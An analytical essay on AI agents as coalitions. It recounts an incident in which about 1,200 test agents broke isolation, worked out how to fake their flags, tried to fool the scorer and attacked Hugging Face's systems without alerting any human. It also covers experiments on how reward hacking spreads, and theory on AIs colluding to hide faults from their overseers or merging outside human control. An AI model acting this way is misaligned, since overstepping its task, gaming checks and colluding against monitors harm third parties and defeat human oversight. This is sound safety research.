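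The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task and its own isolated computer. The test's makers estimate that they accidentally made 30 to 40% of the tasks impossible to solve in the intended way.

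On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task noticed that it could leave messages in a service that all the agents used to install software. It asked for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Most of their joint work over the next few days went into learning how the scorer worked and how to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find information about the scorer there.

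The agents were wrong about what the scorer checked. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so any agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had.

### Who joined and who declined

Most of the agents on the board seem to have had tasks they could not solve. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks discussed there came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved, although that set makes up only 22% of the test. Agents with unsolved tasks had the most to gain from help, but they also kept working for longer, which gave them more time to find the board. The 93% figure therefore doesn't show that they were more willing to join once they found it.

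About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents that happened to have the same task sometimes formed small teams. The agent that started the board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget, and the newcomer became an important coordinator. It reasoned, "We can coordinate broad coalition, but too many duplicate efforts," and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents.

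Wijk and colleagues estimate that this coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to 5% by 11 July, when other agents took over coordinating the attack. Agents also passed on parts of their assignments, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator. It was influential, but the group did not depend on it the way the hospital coalitions in Colosseum depended on the provisioner.

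Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board before the attack soon joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another continued with the attack but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines.

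A third agent vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a dataset, saying it would manipulate a real person, and the agent that had proposed it dropped the idea. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

### Why one large group made sense

Members of a cartel have to divide a limited profit. The agents on the board had nothing to divide, because one agent could use a discovery without leaving less of it for the others. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of finding a trick that works for every task, and the members of a group share whatever they find. If the agents' chances are independent, a group of s agents can expect

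v(s) = s × (1 − 0.99ˢ)

passes in total.

| Agents | Chance that the group finds the trick | Expected passes together | Expected passes if each works alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.96 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 63 | 1 |
| 700 | 99.9% | 699 | 7 |

Any two groups gain by merging, so this game is superadditive. The grand coalition is D_c-stable, and every sequence of merges and splits ends with it. It also meets the core condition, since each member has a better chance of passing in the full group than in any smaller one. Nobody needs side payments, because existing members and newcomers both gain from every merger.

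Joining also took little effort, because an agent could post a message once for everyone to read. Coordination problems slowed the group down but did not break it up. The list of messages grew so long that agents set up separate mailboxes. Some agents overwrote each other's work or ignored requests to pause, and one gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, 19 agents began signing messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them.

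The theory therefore predicts one large coalition among the agents that could meet, which is close to what happened. Most of the tens of thousands of agents never reached the board, but those that did usually joined its shared projects. Joining was even easier than under the merge rule because nobody had to consent to a newcomer.

The coalition's stability is harder to judge. Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think that something outside the group probably ended their runs. There is no sign that the agents had decided to split the coalition.

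The prediction also depends on using the value the agents expected from cooperation rather than its actual value. Once they could produce their flags, they had all they needed to pass, so further cooperation could not improve their scores, and OpenAI confirms that it did not. Someone who knew the true scoring rule and assumed the agents did too would have predicted that the group would stop before attacking anyone.

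### Help that nobody paid for

In the same example, agents have a reason to join the board without doing any work for it. One more agent looking for the trick raises the chance that someone finds it from 63.4% to 63.8% if 100 others are already looking, and by less than a thousandth of a percentage point if 700 are. An agent that cared only about its own score would read the board, leave the shared research to others and work on its own task.

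Wijk and colleagues did not notice this kind of free-riding. The agents preferred work that would help with their own tasks, and a few did little else, but most shared their discoveries even when it had no clear benefit for them. They rarely asked for anything in return. In one of the few explicit trades, an agent offered to run a process for another if the other did the same for it.

Some agents went further and risked failing their own task. For example, the group wanted to know what the scorer did, but scoring began only after an agent submitted its answer, which ended its run. A few agents arranged for information to reach the board after they finished. This could help every agent except the sender, and a mistake could make the sender fail. Other experiments could crash the agent that tried them, and several runs ended that way. Recruiters looked for volunteers among agents with little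 budget left.

Nobody could compensate these volunteers, because an agent cannot share a pass in the test, and a volunteer whose run had ended could not receive a favour later. Agents without side payments should follow the Pareto standard, under which an agent that expected to lose would refuse to volunteer. These agents behaved as if only the total payoff mattered, even though the losers got nothing.

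One agent applied that standard explicitly. It had promised to run an experiment that would probably make it fail its task, then tried to delay for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its word, arguing that the result would help hundreds of others. The first agent noted that it was reluctant to throw away its remaining budget, but concluded, "Rational expected aggregate: sacrifice". The investigators did not confirm whether it ran the experiment. It would have faced no penalty for refusing, just as the vending-machine sellers faced none for breaking their truces.

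### False beliefs and trained habits

Some of these sacrifices seemed small to the volunteers themselves. Many had already seen their flag by a forbidden route and believed that the scorer would fail them whatever they did. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated to end its run for an experiment, then decided that its utility was "maybe already near zero".

A short calculation shows how much this belief matters. Suppose an experiment costs the volunteer a chance q of passing and raises the chance of each of m other agents by d. If the volunteer values another agent's pass at w times its own, it should go ahead when

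q < w × m × d.

If 700 other agents each become a tenth of a percentage point more likely to pass, the group can expect 0.7 extra passes. For volunteering to be worthwhile, an agent with a 35% chance of passing would have to value another agent's success at more than half its own. An agent with a 0.7% chance would only need to value it at more than a hundredth of its own.

However, a completely selfish agent (w = 0) has no reason to volunteer, even if it thinks it is certain to fail. Mistaken beliefs can explain why the agents thought they had little to lose by helping, but not why they wanted to help. This explanation also doesn't fit every case equally well. The agent that first suggested collecting information from the scorer weighed its own chances much as in the formula, and cancelled its own experiment because it thought the risk to its task outweighed the likely benefit.

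Training may have made the agents willing to help. OpenAI trains some models to delegate work to other agents and communicate with them, and it believes the unauthorised contact began as a generalisation of this training. Such contact became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the model had also trained while agents were already using an earlier unintended message board. In *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, Patel (2026) writes that OpenAI was also training the model to keep trying when a task felt impossible.

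A model that has learned to help teammates might continue to do so when the other agents are strangers with different tasks. This would explain why the agents helped others without getting anything in return, and why they readily accepted assignments from coordinators who had no authority over them. The explanation is plausible but untested. The METR and Redwood investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour, and the investigators could not run the internal model themselves because OpenAI had deactivated it.

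Similar policies may also have made the agents look more coordinated than they were. Copies of one model that read the same messages are likely to draw the same conclusions, even if none of them influences the others. For example, two agents invented mailboxes about five hours apart, and the second apparently didn't know about the first. Shared weights could therefore lead many agents to decide to join without any bargaining.

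### Copying or joining for gain

The agents may also have joined because they saw others doing so. One recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It gave two reasons, and it is unclear whether either alone would have been enough for it to continue.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study how cheating spreads. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Agents had instructions not to write code just to satisfy the test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. In most experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' work before submitting their own.

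| What the agent could see | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No other agent's work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

These figures come from several experiments, all with GPT-5.6 Luna. Every other OpenAI model tested also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

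Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw six neighbours' latest code but was not told whether that code had passed. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so visible cheating does not always spread.

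These experiments show that seeing a cheat can cause more cheating, but not that agents copy just because a teammate did it. As Vaid acknowledges, an agent that sees a teammate's cheat also learns a method that works. Even a cheat marked as rejected passes the faulty test, which honest code cannot do, so an agent might copy it to get a better result.

Some of the comparisons suggest that information affected cheating more than the presence of teammates did. Showing a working cheat to agents working alone raised their rate of cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, and putting a teammate's name on it made no difference. Of the agents that saw six honest teammates fail, 14% cheated even though they had no cheat to copy, compared with none of those that saw an empty record. But all 84 agents copied a cheat shown as a teammate's work, while only 72 of 84 copied the same cheat when it was shown as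 their own earlier attempt. The presence of teammates therefore seems to have had some separate effect.

The Hugging Face attack mixed the two influences in the same way. The share of agents on the board who took part rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent found a working way in. That discovery made the attack look more useful, and the agents who joined first gave the rest an example to follow.

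To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to vary what an agent can gain independently of what it sees other agents do. For example, an agent that already knows it has passed has nothing to gain from joining. The researcher should also test separately for a tendency to help, which training may have produced.

| Situation of the agent | If it joins for gain | If it imitates | If it has learned to help |
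|---|---|---|---|
| It could gain, but sees nobody joining and no request for help | Joins | Stays out | Stays out |
| It has already passed and sees many agents joining, but nobody needs help | Stays out | Joins | Stays out |
| It has already passed and sees a request for help, but nobody joining | Stays out | Stays out | Joins |

The existing transcripts could provide a weaker test. If agents joined for gain, agents with solvable tasks should have joined less often after finding the board than agents with impossible tasks. If they joined by imitation, the difference should be small. Wijk and colleagues do not report this comparison.

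An AI model listed the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. Of these agents, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 25 mentioned an assignment or the division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping others or the group; some gave more than one reason. These reasons suggest that the agents joined for gain, but an agent that was following the crowd could also give a practical reason.

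Prevention depends on why agents join. Agents that join for gain should lose interest if their instructions explain the scoring accurately and let them report an impossible task without penalty. Agents that imitate others are influenced more by what they see first. In one of Vaid's experiments, a warning from an honest agent reduced the number of cheaters from 54 to 18 out of 84. In another, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record had already marked it as accepted. A warning on the message board might therefore have done more good before the attack began to succeed than afterwards.

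### How reliable the account is

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and could read only small parts themselves. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, including the list of motives, which they did not have time to check closely. Sol made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. It had also taken part in the attack. The investigators found no case in which it lied to them, but could not rule this out.

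The record of what happened on the board is more complete. Of 100 randomly chosen messages, all but one could be traced to an agent in the collection. But the collection includes only agents that came into contact with the board, so it cannot be used to determine how they differed from the tens of thousands that did not. It also covers only the period up to 13 July, and agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems after that.

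OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report and limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They also admit that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future, which influenced some of their decisions about the text.

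### A case without a victim among the players

The agents' cooperation fits badly with the definition of collusion that Foxabbott and colleagues proposed, although most people would call it collusion. The definition requires at least one player to lose while every colluder gains. The agents were not competing for a limited number of passes, so one agent's success did not lower another's score. The attack harmed Hugging Face and OpenAI, but neither was a player in the test.

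One could add both companies as players whose payoffs fall when somebody breaks into their systems. The attack would then have victims, but the colluders would still gain nothing. The attack did not raise anyone's score, and some volunteers gave up whatever chance they had of passing. Counting expected gains would include the agents who hoped to learn how to fool the scorer, but not a volunteer who knew that only others would benefit.

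Colosseum defines collusion as coordination that steers a team away from its shared goal, which doesn't require a victim. However, this definition assumes that the agents are a team, and OpenAI had given these agents separate tasks and tried to prevent them from communicating. A definition based on breaking that isolation would cover the attack, but it would also cover the agents on the board who helped one another look for the intended solutions to their tasks. OpenAI had not allowed that either, but it did no comparable harm.

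## Agents that share weights or can read each other's code

Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of one model, and many of them helped the others even though it left them worse off. Writers on AI risk have long disagreed about whether more capable systems would also work together, even against the people who run them. The answer matters because people may have to rely on one AI system to check another's work. If both systems would gain by hiding a fault, the checker needs a reason to report it.

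The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, that people can avoid collusion among AI systems. He argues that a few similar systems can collude easily if they communicate freely, see one another's choices over many rounds, and can succeed even when some refuse. In his view, collusion is fragile among many systems with different histories and opposed goals, especially if they have few ways to communicate, decide only once, and fail if any one of them refuses.

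Suppose 20 systems check one another, and each has a 5% chance of reporting a hidden fault. If their choices are independent, all 20 stay silent 36% of the time. With 100 systems, this falls below 1%. But if the systems are copies that always make the same choice, they all stay silent 95% of the time, and adding more copies doesn't help.

Each system also has to guess what the others will do. Suppose successful collusion is worth g to each system, reporting is worth r, and a silent system gets nothing if another one reports. If there are 19 others and each stays silent 95% of the time, collusion succeeds 38% of the time, so staying silent is better than reporting only if g is more than about 2.6 times r. Systems that were certain the others would stay silent would do the same whenever g is greater than r. In that case, "everyone stays silent" and "everyone reports" are both stable, and a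 little doubt can lead the group to report.

Critics reply that systems far more intelligent than people would reach whichever outcome suits them better, even without similar goals. Two AIs that each want control of everything would rather toss a coin for it than let people shut them both down, because a 50% chance of control is better than none. Only directly opposed goals would leave them with nothing to gain from cooperating.

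Others object that this does not make AIs natural allies. An AI with an unusual goal competes with other AIs as well as with people, so it might side with people against another AI. Coalition theory supports this objection, since it does not require coalition members to be the same kind of player. But an AI will prefer partners whose promises it can trust, and the critics expect AIs to predict one another much better than people can predict them.

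Drexler claims only that some arrangements of AI systems resist collusion, so one failed arrangement does not refute him. His critics claim more broadly that sufficiently capable systems would collude under almost any arrangement, but nobody has proved this. The Hugging Face attack doesn't settle the matter, because its many agents were mostly alike and could write to one another freely, and Drexler also expects collusion under those conditions.

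### Merging instead of making a deal

Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, suggested a way for AIs to cooperate without having to trust one another's promises. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. Trading requires bargaining and enforcement, and each side may hide information from the other. A merger avoids some of these problems, but the owners of the new company must keep managers and staff working for the common goal.

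Two AIs might avoid both kinds of cost by building a third AI whose goal is a weighted average of theirs and handing over all their information and property to it. They would need to check the new AI only once, while building it. Dai thinks this would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. He concludes that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily until only one was left.

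Such a merger would avoid the problem of Aumann and Dreze's two farmers, who worked less carefully once they shared their income. Dai's merged AI has no members who could shirk or later leave. The agreement is binding because the original agents have given up everything they could use to break it.

Two AIs that merge would still have to agree on how much weight to give each one's goal. Suppose each contributes 50 hours of computing time. In an hour, the first can make 3 units of what it values, and the second can make 2 units of what it values. With equal weights, the merged AI would spend all 100 hours on the first goal, because 3 is more than 2. The second AI would get nothing, although it could have made 100 units on its own. If its goal had more than 60% of the weight, it would get all the hours. The AIs could avoid these outcomes by agreeing to divide the hours or hold a lottery, but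 they would first have to bargain over the terms.

Dai's proposal also assumes that an AI has a goal that somebody can write down and average with other AIs' goals. The post *why should we expect ais to coordinate well* objects that AIs increasingly seem unlikely to have such explicit goals, so merging values may be no easier for them than for people. The objection is serious for current language models, whose choices can change with the wording of an offer. Future developers might build systems whose goals are easier to isolate, particularly if the ability to merge gave those systems an advantage.

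In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai points out that such an advantage could conflict with human control. An AI that lets people shut it down or change it seemingly could not merge with one that does not. If merging is valuable, AIs under human control would be less attractive partners and might be outcompeted by the others.

### Programs that read each other

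AIs that stay separate could make credible promises by letting others read their code. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced *program equilibrium* to describe this case. Each player submits a program instead of choosing an action, and the programs read one another before acting. The programs are in equilibrium if no player could gain by submitting a different one. Economists had discussed such programs as early as 1984, according to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022).

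The three-firm cartel shows how much this changes. Each firm earns 12 in the cartel and 9 under competition, and a firm that cheats earns 16 while the others keep to the agreement. Suppose each firm submits this program:

*Produce 2 units if all three firms submitted this exact program. Otherwise produce 3.*

If all three firms submit this program, each produces 2 and earns 12. If one submits anything else, the other two programs produce 3 each. The best reply to that is also 3, so the deviating firm earns at most 9. It cannot get the 16, because its rivals' programs read its code before choosing their output. The firms don't need to meet again or care about future profits, so the patience threshold of 4/7 no longer applies.

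The program also determines how the remaining members respond when a firm leaves, which theories of cartels had to assume. Hart and Kurz's γ-stability assumes that they break up, and here they do so automatically. Two firms would not gain by deviating together either, because with the third committed to 3 units, the pair could earn at most 20.25, or about 10.1 each.

Requiring an exact match is fragile, since one extra space in the code would stop the firms from cooperating. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study programs that look for proofs of what each other will do. Their main example is DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". They test it in the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate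 than if they both defect.

DupocBot's decision against a copy of itself seems circular, because each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves this. Roughly, if one can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the statement does have a proof. Here the statement is that both copies cooperate. If it had a short enough proof, each copy would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. By the theorem, then, a proof exists, and the copies find it if their search allows long enough proofs.

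No opponent can exploit DupocBot, because it cooperates only after proving that the opponent will too. The reverse program, which cooperates unless it can prove that the opponent will defect, is less safe. Duclaux and colleagues proved that when the two play each other, DupocBot defects and the reverse program cooperates, whatever the limit on proof length.

A program can also simulate its opponent, although two programs that simulate each other might never finish. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, describe a solution in which a program cooperates without running a simulation with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent. Eventually, one of the simulated programs cooperates without simulating the other, and the chain ends.

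With three players, each simulation in the simplest version starts 2 × (1 − ε) new ones on average, where ε is the probability that a program cooperates without simulating the others. To keep the number of simulations from growing, ε would have to be at least 1/2 with three players and at least 8/9 with ten. This kind of simulation therefore suits pairs better than large cartels.

### Why readable code may not be enough

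A firm could show its rivals the cartel program and secretly run another that produces 4 units. The rivals would each keep producing 2, and the cheating firm would earn 16. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if every player can always change what its program does without changing what the others observe, the only stable outcomes in fixed strategies are those of the ordinary game. In the cartel example, each firm would again earn 9.

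Testing a program without reading it has the same weakness. A program that behaves well on every test can still behave differently in untested situations if it can distinguish them from the tests. This is a practical concern because several of the language models in the vending games suspected that they were in a simulation.

Reading a neural network's code doesn't help much either, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can yet fully interpret. The post that questioned merging compares this to people coordinating by looking at each other's brain scans. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) also point out in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* that a network would need to take in another network at least as large as itself. Most successful models are far larger than their inputs.

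But partial knowledge of the opponent may be enough for cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues gave eight simple programs an imperfect signal of which opponent they faced. A program cooperated if it assigned a high enough probability to facing one it would cooperate with. When programs required 80% confidence and the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome. At 48%, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required 50% confidence needed the signal to remove only 14% of the uncertainty, while programs that required certainty needed it to identify the opponent exactly.

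The sharp jump suggests that a small improvement in what agents know about one another could have a large effect. But the results come from eight hand-written programs in one two-player game, and some depend on an unproved assumption about the length of proofs. Duclaux and colleagues expect the same pattern in language models but did not test any.

Even when players can read each other's programs in full, too many agreements remain possible. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) summarises Tennenholtz's result that programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself. In the cartel, a firm can guarantee itself only zero, because the other two can flood the market. Suppose the programs tell firm 1 to produce 4 units and the others 1 each, and to flood the market if any firm submits a different program. Firm 1 earns 24 and the others 6 each. Firms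 2 and 3 would be better off competing, but neither can gain by changing its program alone.

The firms therefore need to choose the same agreement before they submit their programs. If each submitted one that favoured itself and punished all others by flooding the market, everyone would earn nothing.

### When the other players are copies

Suppose the three firms run copies of one program that always makes the same choice in the same situation. The firms cannot read one another's code and will never meet again. If each copy produces q units, each firm earns q(12 − 3q). This profit is highest, at 12, when q is 2, which is the cartel output.

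If the copies all raised their output to 4, as a cheating firm would, the price would fall to zero and none of them would earn anything. The cartel fails the Nash test because one firm could gain by changing its output while the others keep theirs, but identical copies in identical situations cannot change their output separately.

Copies will not necessarily form a cartel. Three copies of a program that treats its rivals' output as fixed may each settle on 3 units and earn 9, competing even though they choose alike. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational player should cooperate with an exact copy of itself, since its choice does not cause the copy's choice. AI agents' behavior will depend on how training has taught them to treat such situations.

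Suppose a firm does count the link between its choices and its rivals' as a reason. It believes that both rivals will match its output with probability r, and will otherwise produce 2. Keeping to the cartel output of 2 earns it 12, while raising output to 4 earns an expected 16 × (1 − r). The firm should therefore keep to 2 if r is at least 1/4, which is a fairly weak link.

Real copies of a language model may not be so closely linked. They receive different prompts, have different information, and usually generate text with some randomness. If a model often changes its answer to a repeated question, as the models choosing teams did, one copy's answer predicts another's only imperfectly.

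Copying also changes who counts as a player. Idowu and colleagues note that developers can duplicate or modify an agent at almost no cost, whereas coalition theory starts with a fixed set of agents. A rule that seems fair for separate agents, such as equal division, can then reward whoever makes the most copies. Suppose three firms share a cartel profit of 36 equally. If one of them enters a copy as a fourth firm and the others accept it, each share falls from 12 to 9, but the firm that made the copy collects two shares, or 18.

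### Cooperation between similar agents

Oesterheld and colleagues studied agents that are similar but not identical. In their model, two people each submit a policy, and each policy receives a single number measuring how different the two policies are. The people choose their policies independently, so we can apply ordinary game theory without settling whether an agent should treat a copy's choice as its own.

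In one of their examples, an agent that cooperates gives the other 3 points, and an agent that defects keeps 1 point for itself. Each agent has a threshold and is told the difference between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. It cooperates if this reported difference is no higher than its own threshold. If both thresholds are 1, the reported difference is never above 1, so both agents always cooperate.

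If one person lowers their agent's threshold to 0.9, that agent defects 20% of the time, because its threshold is 0.1 lower and the reported difference is 0.1 higher. The other agent defects 10% of the time, because only the reported difference has changed for it. The first agent gains 0.2 points from its own defections and loses 0.3 from the other's, so lowering the threshold leaves it 0.1 points worse off. A noisy measure of similarity is enough to support cooperation here.

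Similarity can also help agents choose among possible agreements. In a class of symmetric games that includes this one, any best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff if difference is measured in a natural way. That would rule out splits as unequal as the cartel's 24, 6 and 6, but the proof covers only two players and depends on conditions on the game and the measure.

Neural networks generally learned to cooperate this way only after they had learned to treat copies of themselves differently from other opponents. In 26 runs, the researchers trained pairs of networks against each other from random starting points, and the networks generally ended in mutual defection. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents, and 26 of these runs ended in partial cooperation. The average score was −2.77, on a scale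 where −5 meant full defection and −1 full cooperation.

### Do language models favour their copies?

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested whether language models behave differently when they think they are playing themselves. In each of 20 rounds, two models received 10 points each and could contribute any number of them to a common pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally. A player that contributes a point gets back only 0.8, so a selfish player should contribute nothing. But if its opponent always matches it, each point brings back 1.6. Two copies that contributed everything would earn 16 points each per round, compared with 10 if they contributed nothing.

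The researchers told some models that they were playing "another AI agent" and others that they were playing themselves. The second statement was false, because GPT-4o was playing Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick was playing Qwen3. The table gives the change in average contributions when both models were told they were playing themselves.

| Instructions to both models | First version of the test | Reworded version |
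|---|---|---|
| Prioritise the common good | 0.4 to 2.8 points lower | 0.5 points lower to 0.4 higher |
| Prioritise your own payoff | 2.0 to 3.3 points higher | 0.6 points lower to 0.5 higher |

The paper's text describes the selfish pairs in the first version as contributing less, which contradicts its table of results. Reasoning about copies could explain why selfish models contributed more, but it cannot explain why models told to value the common good contributed less, since contributing everything would have been best for both players.

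The effects nearly disappeared in the reworded version, in which the researchers also stopped repeating the opponent's name every round and asking for the models' reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 had sometimes taken the repeated rules as a hint to reconsider its strategy, so the reminders may have caused part of the original effect. These results show that the name a model is given for its opponent can change its behaviour, but not that models reliably favour their own copies.

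*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared how 25 models treated real copies of themselves and other models. Most cooperated with their copies about as much as with other models, or more. Anthropic's most capable models, for example, always cooperated with an opponent that always cooperated, and did so much less with one that always defected. Two copies of such a model can therefore cooperate without recognising each other, because each responds well to a cooperative opponent. Copies of models such as GPT-5 Nano, which almost always defected, cooperated little with each other.

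### Three routes to coordination

Agents from the same developer may coordinate because they shared a reward in training, have the same weights, or take instructions from the same deployer. Each of these conditions violates a different assumption of coalition theory.

| What the agents share | Assumption it removes | What could still divide them |
|---|---|---|
| A reward in training | Each agent pursues a payoff of its own | Different information, or training that does not carry over |
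| The same weights | One agent can change its choice while the others keep theirs | Different prompts, observations or random choices |
| Instructions from one deployer | The agents decide for themselves which group to join | Agents that ignore the instructions |

A *shared reward* removes the conflict of interest. Three sellers trained on their total profit have no reason to cheat, because cheating would lower the total from 36 to 32. They need no side payments, threats or common weights to cooperate. But training only shapes behaviour, so sellers that learned to cooperate for a joint reward may not cooperate with strangers or in a new market.

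Agents that share weights can still have different and even opposed goals. They tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so one agent may be unable to leave a group without the others leaving too. But one copy may defect alone if it sees an opportunity that the others don't. For example, if every copy follows the policy "cheat if nobody can notice", only a copy that is unobserved will cheat.

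When one deployer instructs all the agents, the deployer is the player and the agents are its tools. A company that runs all three sellers and tells them to keep output low is a monopolist, not a cartel. Whether the group lasts then depends on the deployer. Shared pricing software is an intermediate case, because each landlord can reject its recommendations or stop using it.

In the Hugging Face attack, no deployer told the agents to work together, but training for teamwork and shared weights could both have contributed to their cooperation. An experiment with the three-firm market could separate these two causes by telling one seller that its rivals have already produced 2 units each and can't change that. If the seller had held back only because copies choose alike, it should now produce 4, since its choice is no longer evidence of theirs. It should still produce 2 if it had learned to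 value the joint profit.
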